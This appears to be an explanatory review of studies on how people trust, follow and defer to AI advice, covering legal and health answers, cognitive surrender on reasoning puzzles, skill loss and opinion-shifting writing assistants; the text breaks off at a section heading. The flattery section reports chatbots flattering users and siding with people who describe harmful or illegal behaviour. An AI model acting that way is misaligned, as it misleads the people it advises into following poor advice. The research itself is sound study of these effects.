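Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, gave 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law to 100 people in the UK. Each person saw ChatGPT's answers to half the cases and specialist lawyers' answers to the other half. They rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, from 1 to 9. Half the participants could see who had written each answer.

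| Average rating | Author hidden | Author shown |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's advice | 7.23 | 7.42 |
| Lawyers' advice | 6.74 | 7.30 |

People who were not told who wrote the advice preferred ChatGPT's to the lawyers' by about half a point. Among people who were told, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the change came from higher ratings for the lawyers. ChatGPT's ratings were no lower when people knew the answers came from a machine. The evidence that knowing the source changed the preference is weak, since it comes from one comparison between two groups of 50, but the preference for ChatGPT appeared again among 78 new people who were not told the source (7.08 against 6.82).

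In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell whether a lawyer or ChatGPT had written each answer. Given one answer from each, their ratings would rank the two correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some people in the earlier experiments may therefore have recognised ChatGPT's answers and still preferred them.

Schneiders and colleagues did not test whether the advice was correct, and one of their cases suggests that a lay reader would struggle to tell. The question concerns a father's ticket under what the user calls "the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT's answer uses that name and explains what the law forbids. The lawyer first wonders whether the father was driving a car, because the user wrote that he "rode" over a speed bump, then presumes that the ticket refers to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explains that section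 instead. To someone who does not know the law, the lawyer's opening doubt could look like indecision. ChatGPT's answers were shorter on average (124 words against 170) but scored as harder to read, and the researchers suggest that people may have mistaken difficult language for good advice.

Trust in health information also depends on both who wrote the text and who is said to have written it. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, surveyed 142 people, each of whom read text written only by professionals or only by an LLM. The researchers labelled some of the LLM's text as a professional's and some of the professionals' text as AI-generated. People trusted the LLM's text more, but they also trusted text more when it had a human label, whoever had written it. A laboratory study with 40 people supported both results, which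 suggest that people most trust text written by an LLM and labelled as a professional's.

This would matter little if people preferred the better text. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024) tested whether they do, using 150 questions from an online health service. Four physicians rated the accuracy of answers from GPT-3, an early LLM, and 44 per cent fell into a "low accuracy" group. Lay people then rated the trustworthiness of a selection of AI and doctors' answers from 1 to 5, without knowing the sources. The AI's accurate answers averaged 4.26, its inaccurate ones 4.06 and the doctors' answers 3.85. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but even if people trusted the inaccurate AI answers only as much as the doctors' answers, how an answer reads would be a poor guide to its accuracy.

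GPT-3 is several generations old, so we can't infer anything about current chatbots from the 44 per cent figure. The doctors' answers were also forum posts, some with misspellings and missing words, which made the AI's prose look good by comparison. The result about readers is harder to dismiss, because they marked the inaccurate answers down by only a fifth of a point.

Knowing the source of an answer also influences experts. In the same study, physicians who knew which answers came from the AI rated them below the doctors' answers, while a different panel who did not know saw no significant difference. The size of these effects varies. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study in which people trusted identical cybersecurity advice less when told it came from AI, but labels made little difference to most of the ratings Shekar and colleagues collected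 from laypeople.

An adviser's label is a useful cue when the advisers it covers have a known record. "Lawyer" implies training, a licence and the risk of a negligence claim, but "AI" covers both GPT-3 and systems that prove new theorems. A tenant with a legal question therefore learns little from the label "AI" unless she also knows which system she is using and how well it has answered questions like hers.

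### Confidence, manner and flattery

Lawyers hedge, according to Schneiders and colleagues, because they have reputations and licences to protect, while LLMs often sound too sure. But a cautious answer can also mislead. One patient in the study by Shekar and colleagues asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained why. GPT-3's answer was that the surgery might help but "this is not guaranteed", which was more tentative and, if the doctor was right, worse. An adviser's confidence or doubt is therefore a useful cue only when it matches how likely the answer is to be right.

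A human-like manner is a worse cue. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that people ordinarily take language to express someone's beliefs and feelings, so fluent and responsive text gives them the impression of a mind behind it. They call this "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds. Knowing that they are talking to a computer may not remove people's impression. The review claims that this impression can be much stronger than the evidence for it, but not that everything people attribute to a chatbot is mistaken.

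Repeated conversation seems to strengthen people's trust whether or not the advice gets better. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations, others a version that drew on a questionnaire about them, and the rest a version with no personal information. With each session, people in all three groups rated the chatbot as more competent and felt closer to it. They also became more willing to take its advice, but their ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change. They may have learned something about its competence that this measure missed, but it seems more likely that they were getting used to it.

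By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts, after allowing for how they had felt at the start. They had become less comfortable asking people in the group whose chatbot had a memory and in the group without personalisation, but not in the questionnaire group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that draws on personal data seems like a machine, and so is a poor substitute for a friend, while one that remembers earlier conversations seems more human. This explanation is a guess. Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so it is also hard to know how much their comfort would have changed without one.

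Flattery may be the most misleading cue. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of them said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of a control group who had talked to it about hobbies. They were about as likely to follow high-stakes advice as low-stakes advice. In an exploratory analysis, people followed advice more often when the chatbot had flattered them more.

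The trial did not vary flattery deliberately, and people who seek approval may prompt more flattery from a chatbot and also be more willing to take its advice. But praise is not evidence that the advice is good, and chatbots give praise easily. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) describes a study in *Science* which found that chatbots tended to side even with users who described harmful or illegal behaviour.

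### Cost, privacy and the kind of question

The lawyers in the legal study often took days or weeks to reply, while ChatGPT answered almost at once. Schneiders and colleagues also cite research in which people thought chatbots might suit embarrassing health problems, because they offer more anonymity, but were less keen to use them for severe ones. Speed, price and privacy are good reasons to ask a chatbot, but they are almost no evidence that its answer is right. Privacy might improve the answer a little if it leads people to mention embarrassing details that matter. If the tenant cannot afford a lawyer, though, she should compare the chatbot with her own guess or her friend's, and it only has to be better than those.

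People also consider the kind of question. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite evidence that consumers hesitate to use algorithms for medical decisions and tasks that seem subjective, although more than a billion people let Google Maps choose their route. But in the experiments by Logg and colleagues, people preferred an algorithm for forecasting romantic attraction, which also seems subjective. In a blind comparison described by Knowledge at Wharton, participants preferred an AI's ethical advice to that of the philosopher and advice columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah 59.6 per cent of the time.

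A forecast of attraction can be checked when the two people meet, even though attraction feels subjective, so an algorithm can build up a record of accuracy. Appiah's column, like most moral advice, has no such record, so the 59.6 per cent measures only which advice people liked. People can judge fairly well from the kind of question whether anyone could have tested an adviser on it, but not which adviser would do better.

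### What product managers keep for themselves

At work, people choose between the AI and themselves more often than between the AI and another adviser. *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice among product managers at Microsoft, who connect business goals and user needs with what engineers can build. The researchers emailed 5,111 product managers in spring 2025 and received 885 replies. They interviewed 15 and, with permission, examined usage records for 731. People who reported using AI more often tended to use Microsoft's Copilot more, but the correlation was only 0.37.

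Among those who did not manage staff, 73 per cent used AI to draft or refine documents and 52 per cent to summarise them. When asked what limited their use, 47 per cent mentioned poor or inaccurate output, and 13 per cent said they had abandoned a tool after a bad start. This resembles the algorithm aversion described in 2015, and it could lead people to miss out on tools that have since improved. One manager responded by telling the team to try again after a few weeks.

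Ulloa and colleagues grouped people's stated reasons for delegating a task to AI or doing it themselves into three categories: identity, accountability, and personal and social dynamics. A former journalist did not delegate writing because they valued their own voice. Someone who had delegated a newsletter noted that it still went out under their own name, so mistakes would make them look bad. One person was reluctant to use AI because their colleagues disliked it, and another worked for leaders who still wanted meeting notes taken by hand. There was also social pressure to use AI, and one respondent complained that people were advertising trivial uses of it to seem relevant.

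Only accountability has much to do with reliability, and only indirectly. People who expect to be blamed for mistakes have a reason to ask whether they can check the output, and one respondent would not trust the output without a quick way to check it. But being answerable for a task does not make someone better at it. The professional forecasters in the experiments by Logg and colleagues may well have felt responsible for their forecasts, and they lost accuracy by doing too much of the work themselves. The journalist's reason would hold even if the AI wrote better, because it is about what they want their job to be.

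Many of the product managers were happy to hand over notes, formatting and status updates, and some wanted to keep specifications and strategy for themselves. This division is close to the one between organisational labour and judgement, but several who managed staff also used AI in performance reviews, for example to find trends in what colleagues had said about someone. Finding those trends takes judgement, as summarising the letters of complaint did, even though it may feel like clerical work.

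The setting limits how far these findings apply. Microsoft sells AI tools and urges its staff to use them, and all the researchers were affiliated with Microsoft. The findings also rely on the reasons employees were willing to give, and few would volunteer that they kept a task to protect their job.

### How many people ask, and how many hand over the decision

Akbulut and colleagues cite 2026 surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day. The gap between the countries may partly reflect question wording, since the figures come from different surveys. The figures also cover every kind of use, from editing an email to seeking advice about a marriage. Figures for personal advice are older and less precise. Luettgau and colleagues estimate from consumer surveys and usage data that up to 20 per cent of LLM users regularly ask for it. In an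 earlier survey cited by Schneiders and colleagues, 45 per cent of people said they would be likely to ask an LLM for legal advice in future, ranging from 25 per cent for civil disputes to 58 per cent for tenancy law.

A person can consult a chatbot without handing over the decision. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) reserves the term "AI delegation" for cases where someone builds an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. By this definition, a tenant who asks a chatbot about a housing problem and then rings a housing charity has not delegated. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that existing studies do not show delegation to be widespread, because most measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use. People can also use a chatbot while doubting it. *Generative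 AI User Experience* (Zhai, 2026) cites research in which students used ChatGPT for brainstorming and summaries but considered it less reliable as a source of information.

Luettgau and colleagues came closer in their trial, because they asked people what they had done. But they relied on people's memories and had no group with a human adviser, so the trial cannot show that people follow chatbots more readily than they follow friends. Following advice also doesn't imply that someone stopped thinking. A person who was already planning to see a doctor and hears the same from a chatbot will truthfully report following its advice.

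Better evidence would come from watching people decide. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) does this for small computer operations that users can either carry out themselves or hand to an AI agent. Experiments with reasoning puzzles can count how often people who ask for an answer accept a wrong one, and in conversation logs, some users treat the AI as their superior. For a decision like the tenant's, researchers would also need to know whom else she consulted and what she would have done without the chatbot.

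## Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Researchers can measure how often people accept a chatbot's wrong answers by asking questions with known answers and controlling the chatbot's replies. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments that did this with 1,372 people. The experiments used the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every item suggests a quick wrong answer. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents. The right answer is five cents, because with a ten-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

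*The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) notes that the Cognitive Reflection Test has long been criticised as a measure of how reflective people are, and calls for new items because so many people have already seen the classic ones. Shaw and Nave used seven reworded items. The criticism also matters less for their study, because they mainly compared people answering the same items with and without a chatbot.

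The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o embedded in the survey page. For each item, hidden instructions made it give a randomly chosen answer, either the right one or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. People could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed the final answer themselves.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the items right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent right when its answer was wrong. These figures include the almost half of items on which people never consulted it. When they did consult it, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong answers 79.8 per cent of the time. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 per cent on average, compared with 65.3 per cent for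 people working alone.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each item. Everyone answered one item without the chatbot, with 46.9 per cent accuracy when there was no time limit and 32.6 per cent when there was one. The time limit also lowered accuracy among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, but their accuracy depended far more on whether the chatbot was right. Under time pressure, they answered 71.3 per cent of items correctly when the chatbot was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. They followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit as without it.

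The third experiment tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each item whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for people who had neither rewards nor feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2 per cent against 87.6), so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

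Shaw and Nave gave the rewards and the feedback to the same people, so it is unclear which helped. The feedback may have done more than motivate people, because it also showed them that the chatbot was often wrong. People in the first experiment had no easy way to discover that. People who got feedback still followed more than half of the wrong answers, though with only seven items they had little time to learn.

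### Offloading and surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into a fast, intuitive "System 1" and a slow, deliberate "System 2". Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" outside the brain and distinguish two ways of using it. In cognitive offloading, a person gives a tool one defined step but still directs and checks the reasoning, as an accountant does with a calculator. In cognitive surrender, the person simply adopts the tool's answer.

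To distinguish surrender from offloading, Shaw and Nave looked at the items on which someone consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer. Across the three experiments, people followed the wrong answer in 73.2 per cent of these cases, which counted as surrender. In 19.7 per cent they rejected it and answered correctly, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent they rejected it but still got the item wrong. Rewards and feedback raised the offloading share to 37.1 per cent, and time pressure cut it to 6.2 per cent.

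People who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, while those who enjoy effortful thinking and those who scored higher on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to. The link with test scores may be partly due to the puzzles themselves, since someone who can solve them has a better answer than the chatbot's.

These categories describe how people thought, but they are assigned based on what people answered. Someone who works through the chatbot's explanation and finds it convincing counts as surrendering, while someone who rejects the chatbot's answer on a hunch and happens to be right counts as offloading. The measure also leaves out all cases where the chatbot was right, in which checking its answer and copying it lead to the same result.

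Another difficulty is that the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 per cent of the time. But people working alone got about 54 per cent of items wrong, presumably often with the same tempting answer. The chatbot's wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all items, or about 27 points over the 53 per cent of items on which people consulted it. If those people would otherwise have done as well as the group without a chatbot, it turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27 per cent of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong. In most of the other cases, they would have been wrong without it.

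So a person who thought "ten cents" and then got the same answer from the chatbot may not have given up her own judgement, because the chatbot gave the answer she already had. To distinguish her from someone who never thought about the puzzle, researchers would need each person's answer from before the consultation, which Shaw and Nave do not report.

### When having the chatbot helps

Shaw and Nave made the chatbot wrong on about half of the items, which is far worse than a current chatbot would do on puzzles like these. What would happen with a better one? Suppose that people behaved as they did in the first experiment and that the chatbot was right on a share *p* of items. Their average accuracy would be

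71.0*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*),

which exceeds the 45.8 per cent that people achieved alone when

*p* > (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36.

The chatbot therefore raises average accuracy if it is right on more than about 36 per cent of items. Even if it were right on 50 per cent, average accuracy would be about 51 per cent, so the participants probably did slightly better with the chatbot than they would have without it. The break-even point depends on how well people do alone, as the third experiment shows.

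| Accuracy (per cent) | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 | 36 |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 | 31 |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 | 53 |

People who tried harder solved more puzzles correctly on their own, so a chatbot had to be more accurate to help them. One that was right half the time did not help them on average.

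If the chatbot were right on 95 per cent of items, people who behaved as in the first experiment would average about 69 per cent, while someone who copied every answer would score 95. On this measure, the first group's mistake would be relying on the chatbot too little, though in practice people would probably consult such a chatbot more often. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may be the best policy when the system is better than the person. Their results do little to weaken this track-record argument for deference.

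Still, following a usually good source doesn't mean never checking it. Adding up the price of a bat and a ball takes a few seconds. Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the source is to be wrong, how likely the check is to reveal it and how much a mistake would cost. Suppose that a chatbot is right about 95 per cent of questions like the tenant's about her dog, that a call to a housing charity would catch 80 per cent of its errors, and that acting on a wrong answer would cost her £2,000. The call is then worth up to

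0.05 × 0.80 × £2,000 = £80

of her time and trouble. By the same reasoning, a person with nothing to lose on a puzzle about a bat has little reason to check the answer. Most participants in the first experiment were probably relying on a source that had served them well before, on a task they did not much care about. "Surrender" seems too strong a word for that, although it would fit someone who treated the tenant's question in the same way.

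### What the rise in confidence adds

The participants' added confidence is harder to defend. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised confidence by 11.7 points but average accuracy by only about 5. People working alone were overconfident by about 20 points, and those with the chatbot by about 26.

Part of this is reasonable, because someone who believes that a source is nearly always right should feel surer after consulting it, and the participants did not know that the researchers had tampered with this one. But in the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every item, people were about equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong. People use doubt to decide what to check, so if the tenant feels just as sure about her chatbot's mistakes as about its correct answers, she can't tell which ones justify a call to the charity. Confidence was still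 of some use, since the answers people felt surer about were more likely to be right.

### Saying "I don't know"

In their experiments, Shaw and Nave counted only whether people were right or wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that this leaves out the choice not to answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. People could always decline to answer.

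In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. When the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, they were 35 and 1 per cent. One experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

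People with AI were also right less often. Without money at stake, they answered 9.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without AI. If they had used the AI only where they had no idea, they would have got about as many right as the others, so some of them must have given up answers they knew or would have reached. This is better evidence of surrender than the puzzles provide, because most people would not have given the AI's wrong answers on their own. It also comes from a different team using different questions, though two of the team's members had already argued that plausible language is replacing evaluation.

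Marcoccia and colleagues made the advice bad to rule out sensible reliance on a good tool as an explanation for the result. This works only partly, because the participants did not know the advice was bad. If someone asks a source she trusts what colour the uniform was and gets an answer, it is natural for her to stop saying that she doesn't know.

In the experiments with money, people gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it paid to answer whenever they were more than 50 per cent likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, which usually made answering the sensible choice. But they were right on only 17 per cent of the questions and declined 2 per cent, so they lost about 6.4 cents per question. People without AI also declined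 too rarely, and lost about 1.3 cents per question. The AI group's main error was therefore believing the advice, which largely explains why they were so willing to answer.

Reminding people of the payments before every question helped a little. People with AI then declined 8 per cent of questions instead of 2, and consulted the AI less often. Marcoccia and colleagues say they have not tested what happens when the advice is usually right. They also found that some newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of the film questions correctly.

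### Questions without an answer key

Both sets of experiments depend on an answer key, but the shop manager's 200 letters of complaint don't have one. If she changes the chatbot's heading from "communication" to "lateness", researchers can't say whether she was right to overrule it. If she keeps eight of its ten headings, she may have surrendered to the chatbot, or she may have read the letters and agreed with it.

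The puzzles also fix the question in advance. Everyone had to work out the same price, and the chatbot could not persuade them that some other price mattered more. But when a chatbot summarises letters for the manager, it influences what the manager thinks the problem is. Experiments with writing assistants can detect this influence by comparing the opinions of people who had an assistant with those of people who did not, but the comparison does not show which opinions are better.

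It is not clear whether people would surrender more or less on such questions. The manager might accept more of the chatbot's answers because she has no quick check like adding up the two prices, or fewer because she knows her business and may have had a view before she asked. Shaw and Nave say their test captures one specific form of thinking, and suggest trying moral judgements and everyday decisions next.

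### Making people stop before they accept

To get people to check an AI's work, designers have tried "cognitive forcing functions", steps people must complete before continuing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such steps on writing tasks, where judging the AI's work takes more than checking a number. In each of five tasks, 214 people saw a plan from GPT-4o and a draft based on it. One task, finding the main themes in reviews of an app, was much like the manager's. In that task and two others, the researchers had planted an error in the plan that carried over into the draft.

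A control group only clicked "Proceed". A second group had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A third had to choose the most critical step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. The fourth did both exercises. Everyone then gave written feedback, which the researchers scored on whether it correctly identified a planted error or the absence of one.

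According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions exercise reduced overreliance most effectively. But the group that did it significantly outperformed only the "what if" group. In the main comparison, it did not differ significantly in accuracy or overreliance from people who just clicked "Proceed", so this comparison does not show that adding the exercise is better than adding nothing.

In an appendix analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, at 33 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the control group. The order of the tasks is also reversed, with people doing worse on tasks with planted errors in the raw results but better in the adjusted results. Since everyone did all five tasks, adjusting for personal differences should not have this effect. The statistical model may have counted wrong judgements as right ones,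 in which case the adjusted analysis would favour the assumptions exercise, but the paper does not establish whether this happened.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest how such a step might help. One person had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. When asked about its assumptions, they went back to a step of the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information the task had never provided. The manager might notice that a chatbot had assumed the longest letters were the most important. Another interviewee said the "what if" questions interrupted their thinking. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which the steps that best reduced overreliance were often the most frustrating. A company that wants its product to feel easy therefore has a reason to leave them out.

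### Losing and regaining judgement on a long project

In the puzzle experiments, accepting a wrong answer affected only that item, but on a longer project, each accepted answer can make the next one harder to judge. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) studied 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria, who worked in teams to design and build a web application over a semester. The course encouraged them to use AI. Nearly half had never done web development, and the deadlines were tight.

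Some students let AI set up the first version of their system and so handed it design decisions, often while saying they made those decisions themselves. They then had to fix errors in code they did not understand. When the researchers asked students what they did with information they could not check, one said they would try to keep going, and another said, "Cross your fingers." One student checked an AI model's answer by asking a second model, which gave similar answers. Several said they felt ashamed of depending on AI or that the finished work did not feel like theirs.

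One student explained that nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, so it made sense to trust it. This could be a good argument for any single bug, and it resembles the case for deferring to a better judge. But after following it for months, the team had a program they could not repair, and so even less reason to rely on themselves. An argument that is sound for one decision can fail over a series of decisions when each one affects how well people can make the next.

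Other students kept their judgement or regained it. One had used the same tools in an earlier job, and so reviewed and understood all the code that AI wrote. Another team let AI write almost everything until, they said, it "failed spectacularly". After watching three hours of tutorials on their software framework, they could see where the AI was getting it wrong. Students also asked for code in small steps that they could test, or had the AI write a plan that they edited before it wrote any code. They said that easier deadlines and teaching on how to work with AI had helped. Regaining judgement did not always mean using AI less, as one student found better ways of working but still relied heavily on it.

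Cassee and colleagues did not count how many students surrendered, and say that their method could not support a count. They also left out some teams that had argued or had members who contributed little, which may have made the discussions more harmonious than the class as a whole. The students' accounts are most useful for showing how dependence can develop and how surveys can miss problems. Almost all the students said in multiple-choice answers that AI had saved time or helped them reach their goals, and those answers showed little sign of the trouble they described in their own words.

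### What happens to skill

The students' accounts raise the question of whether people who rely on AI learn less. According to Cassee and colleagues, *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities, and those who trusted AI and used it routinely reported less cognitive engagement, which includes reflecting on their own understanding. The survey can't show whether AI caused the difference, since students who already reflect less may find AI more attractive.

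*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and others in which about 1,000 students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to GPT-4. Access improved their performance during practice by 48 per cent but lowered their scores on a later exam, taken without GPT-4, by 17 per cent.

Rismanchian and colleagues looked for the same effect outside an experiment, in ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that require moving objects on the screen. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9 per cent relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3 per cent among high school students and did not detectably change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. This relative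 decline did not appear in supervised placement tests, which suggests that students had not simply become faster at word problems.

On later supervised questions, the odds that college students answered a word problem correctly fell by 25 per cent relative to graph problems. A student who would once have had a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly would now have a chance of about 53 per cent, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 per cent to just under 60. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85 per cent, as one would expect if students were using AI during them.

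The researchers inferred AI use from these patterns and did not observe it. Four of the five work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS, although a finding that students learn less from its word problems does not obviously serve the company's interests. They call the result an indicator of cognitive surrender, but a student who pastes in her homework may only want to finish and may not care whether the answer is true. If so, she has handed over the exercise without deferring to the chatbot about anything, and she still loses the practice.

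## Writing assistants that favour one side

Someone who asks a chatbot to solve a puzzle knows she is asking for an answer, but someone who lets an email program finish her sentences usually thinks she has her own answer and only needs help with the wording. If the tool also influences what she says, she has handed over some of her judgement without meaning to. Researchers have tested whether this happens by using assistants that favour one side of an argument.

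### The 2023 experiment

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the US to reply to an online discussion post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation when they paused for about a second and a half. Participants could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or carry on typing. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for about half of these people and criticise it for the rest.

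Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and people who used the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinions about as far in the other direction.

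Haste explains part of the result, as paid participants might have pressed the tab key just to finish sooner. The assistants changed the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds about twice as much as the posts of people who took four to six minutes. But the slower writers' posts still clearly differed between groups. People with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 per cent whole from the assistant.

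Few people noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the suggestions, 10 per cent thought them unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) that "the process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

The researchers did not ask for people's opinions before the task, because they worried that people would then stick to them. Instead, they asked afterwards what people had thought beforehand, but the assistant seems to have shifted those answers too.

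### Baselines, lists and warnings

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues filled this gap in a study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, and some received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all favouring the tests. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing without an assistant. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who had written alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

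In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions and, weeks later, each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with the claim that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who had the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's side, while the control group did not.

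About three-quarters of the people who saw the suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others right afterwards. Neither step reduced the shift, as Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

This is less surprising than it sounds, because an essay on the death penalty has no correct answer. Nobody could give the writers the kind of feedback that some people got on the puzzles. A writer who is warned that the suggestions lean one way still does not know what she would have written without them.

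### Why opinions move

Reading the same arguments in a list did not work as well as receiving the suggestions, so the effect probably did not come only from arguments that people had not thought of. People saw the list once, before they began, whereas the suggestions arrived while they were writing, continued their own sentences and were hard to ignore. The result suggests that the way people receive an argument matters, but it does not show which of these differences is responsible.

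Another explanation is that writing a view commits the writer to it. A person who has just defended standardised tests may adjust her opinion to match, or infer from her own essay that she must favour them. Williams-Ceci mentioned both possibilities to Dolan, along with a third, that the AI's arguments were the ones that came to mind most easily afterwards. The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations. In the first experiment, about 30 per cent of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions moved as well. This does not rule out commitment, because they could have followed its suggestions in their own words.

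For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, replaying each person's session to prompt their memory. One participant had planned to write mainly about its benefits, but took up suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". This participant reworded suggestions to avoid copying, and described the result as "the same ideas, but just written differently". Others disagreed with a suggestion and wrote a rebuttal, so the suggestion still determined their topic.

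The researchers also analysed 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that a person's essay mentioned it. If one writer in five would otherwise raise a topic, about one in two would do so after seeing a suggestion. The odds that people wrote about the topic in their own words rose by 65 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the influence, because the assistant continues whatever someone has begun. A person already writing about bullying will see more suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. The difference between the groups is better evidence, because the original researchers assigned people to them at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global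 connections.

Convenience is also a factor. Interviewees said that deciding whether they agreed with a sentence took less effort than writing one, and some began accepting suggestions before they had read to the end. On average, people accepted about 31 per cent of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5 per cent sooner, probably because reading and judging the suggestions took up much of the time they saved on typing. They felt in control because they could reject any sentence, although they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

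An experiment could separate these explanations by showing people slanted suggestions while requiring them to argue the opposite case. Their opinions should still move towards the AI's side if exposure to the suggestions changes them, but towards what they wrote if commitment does.

### Assistants with no instructions to take sides

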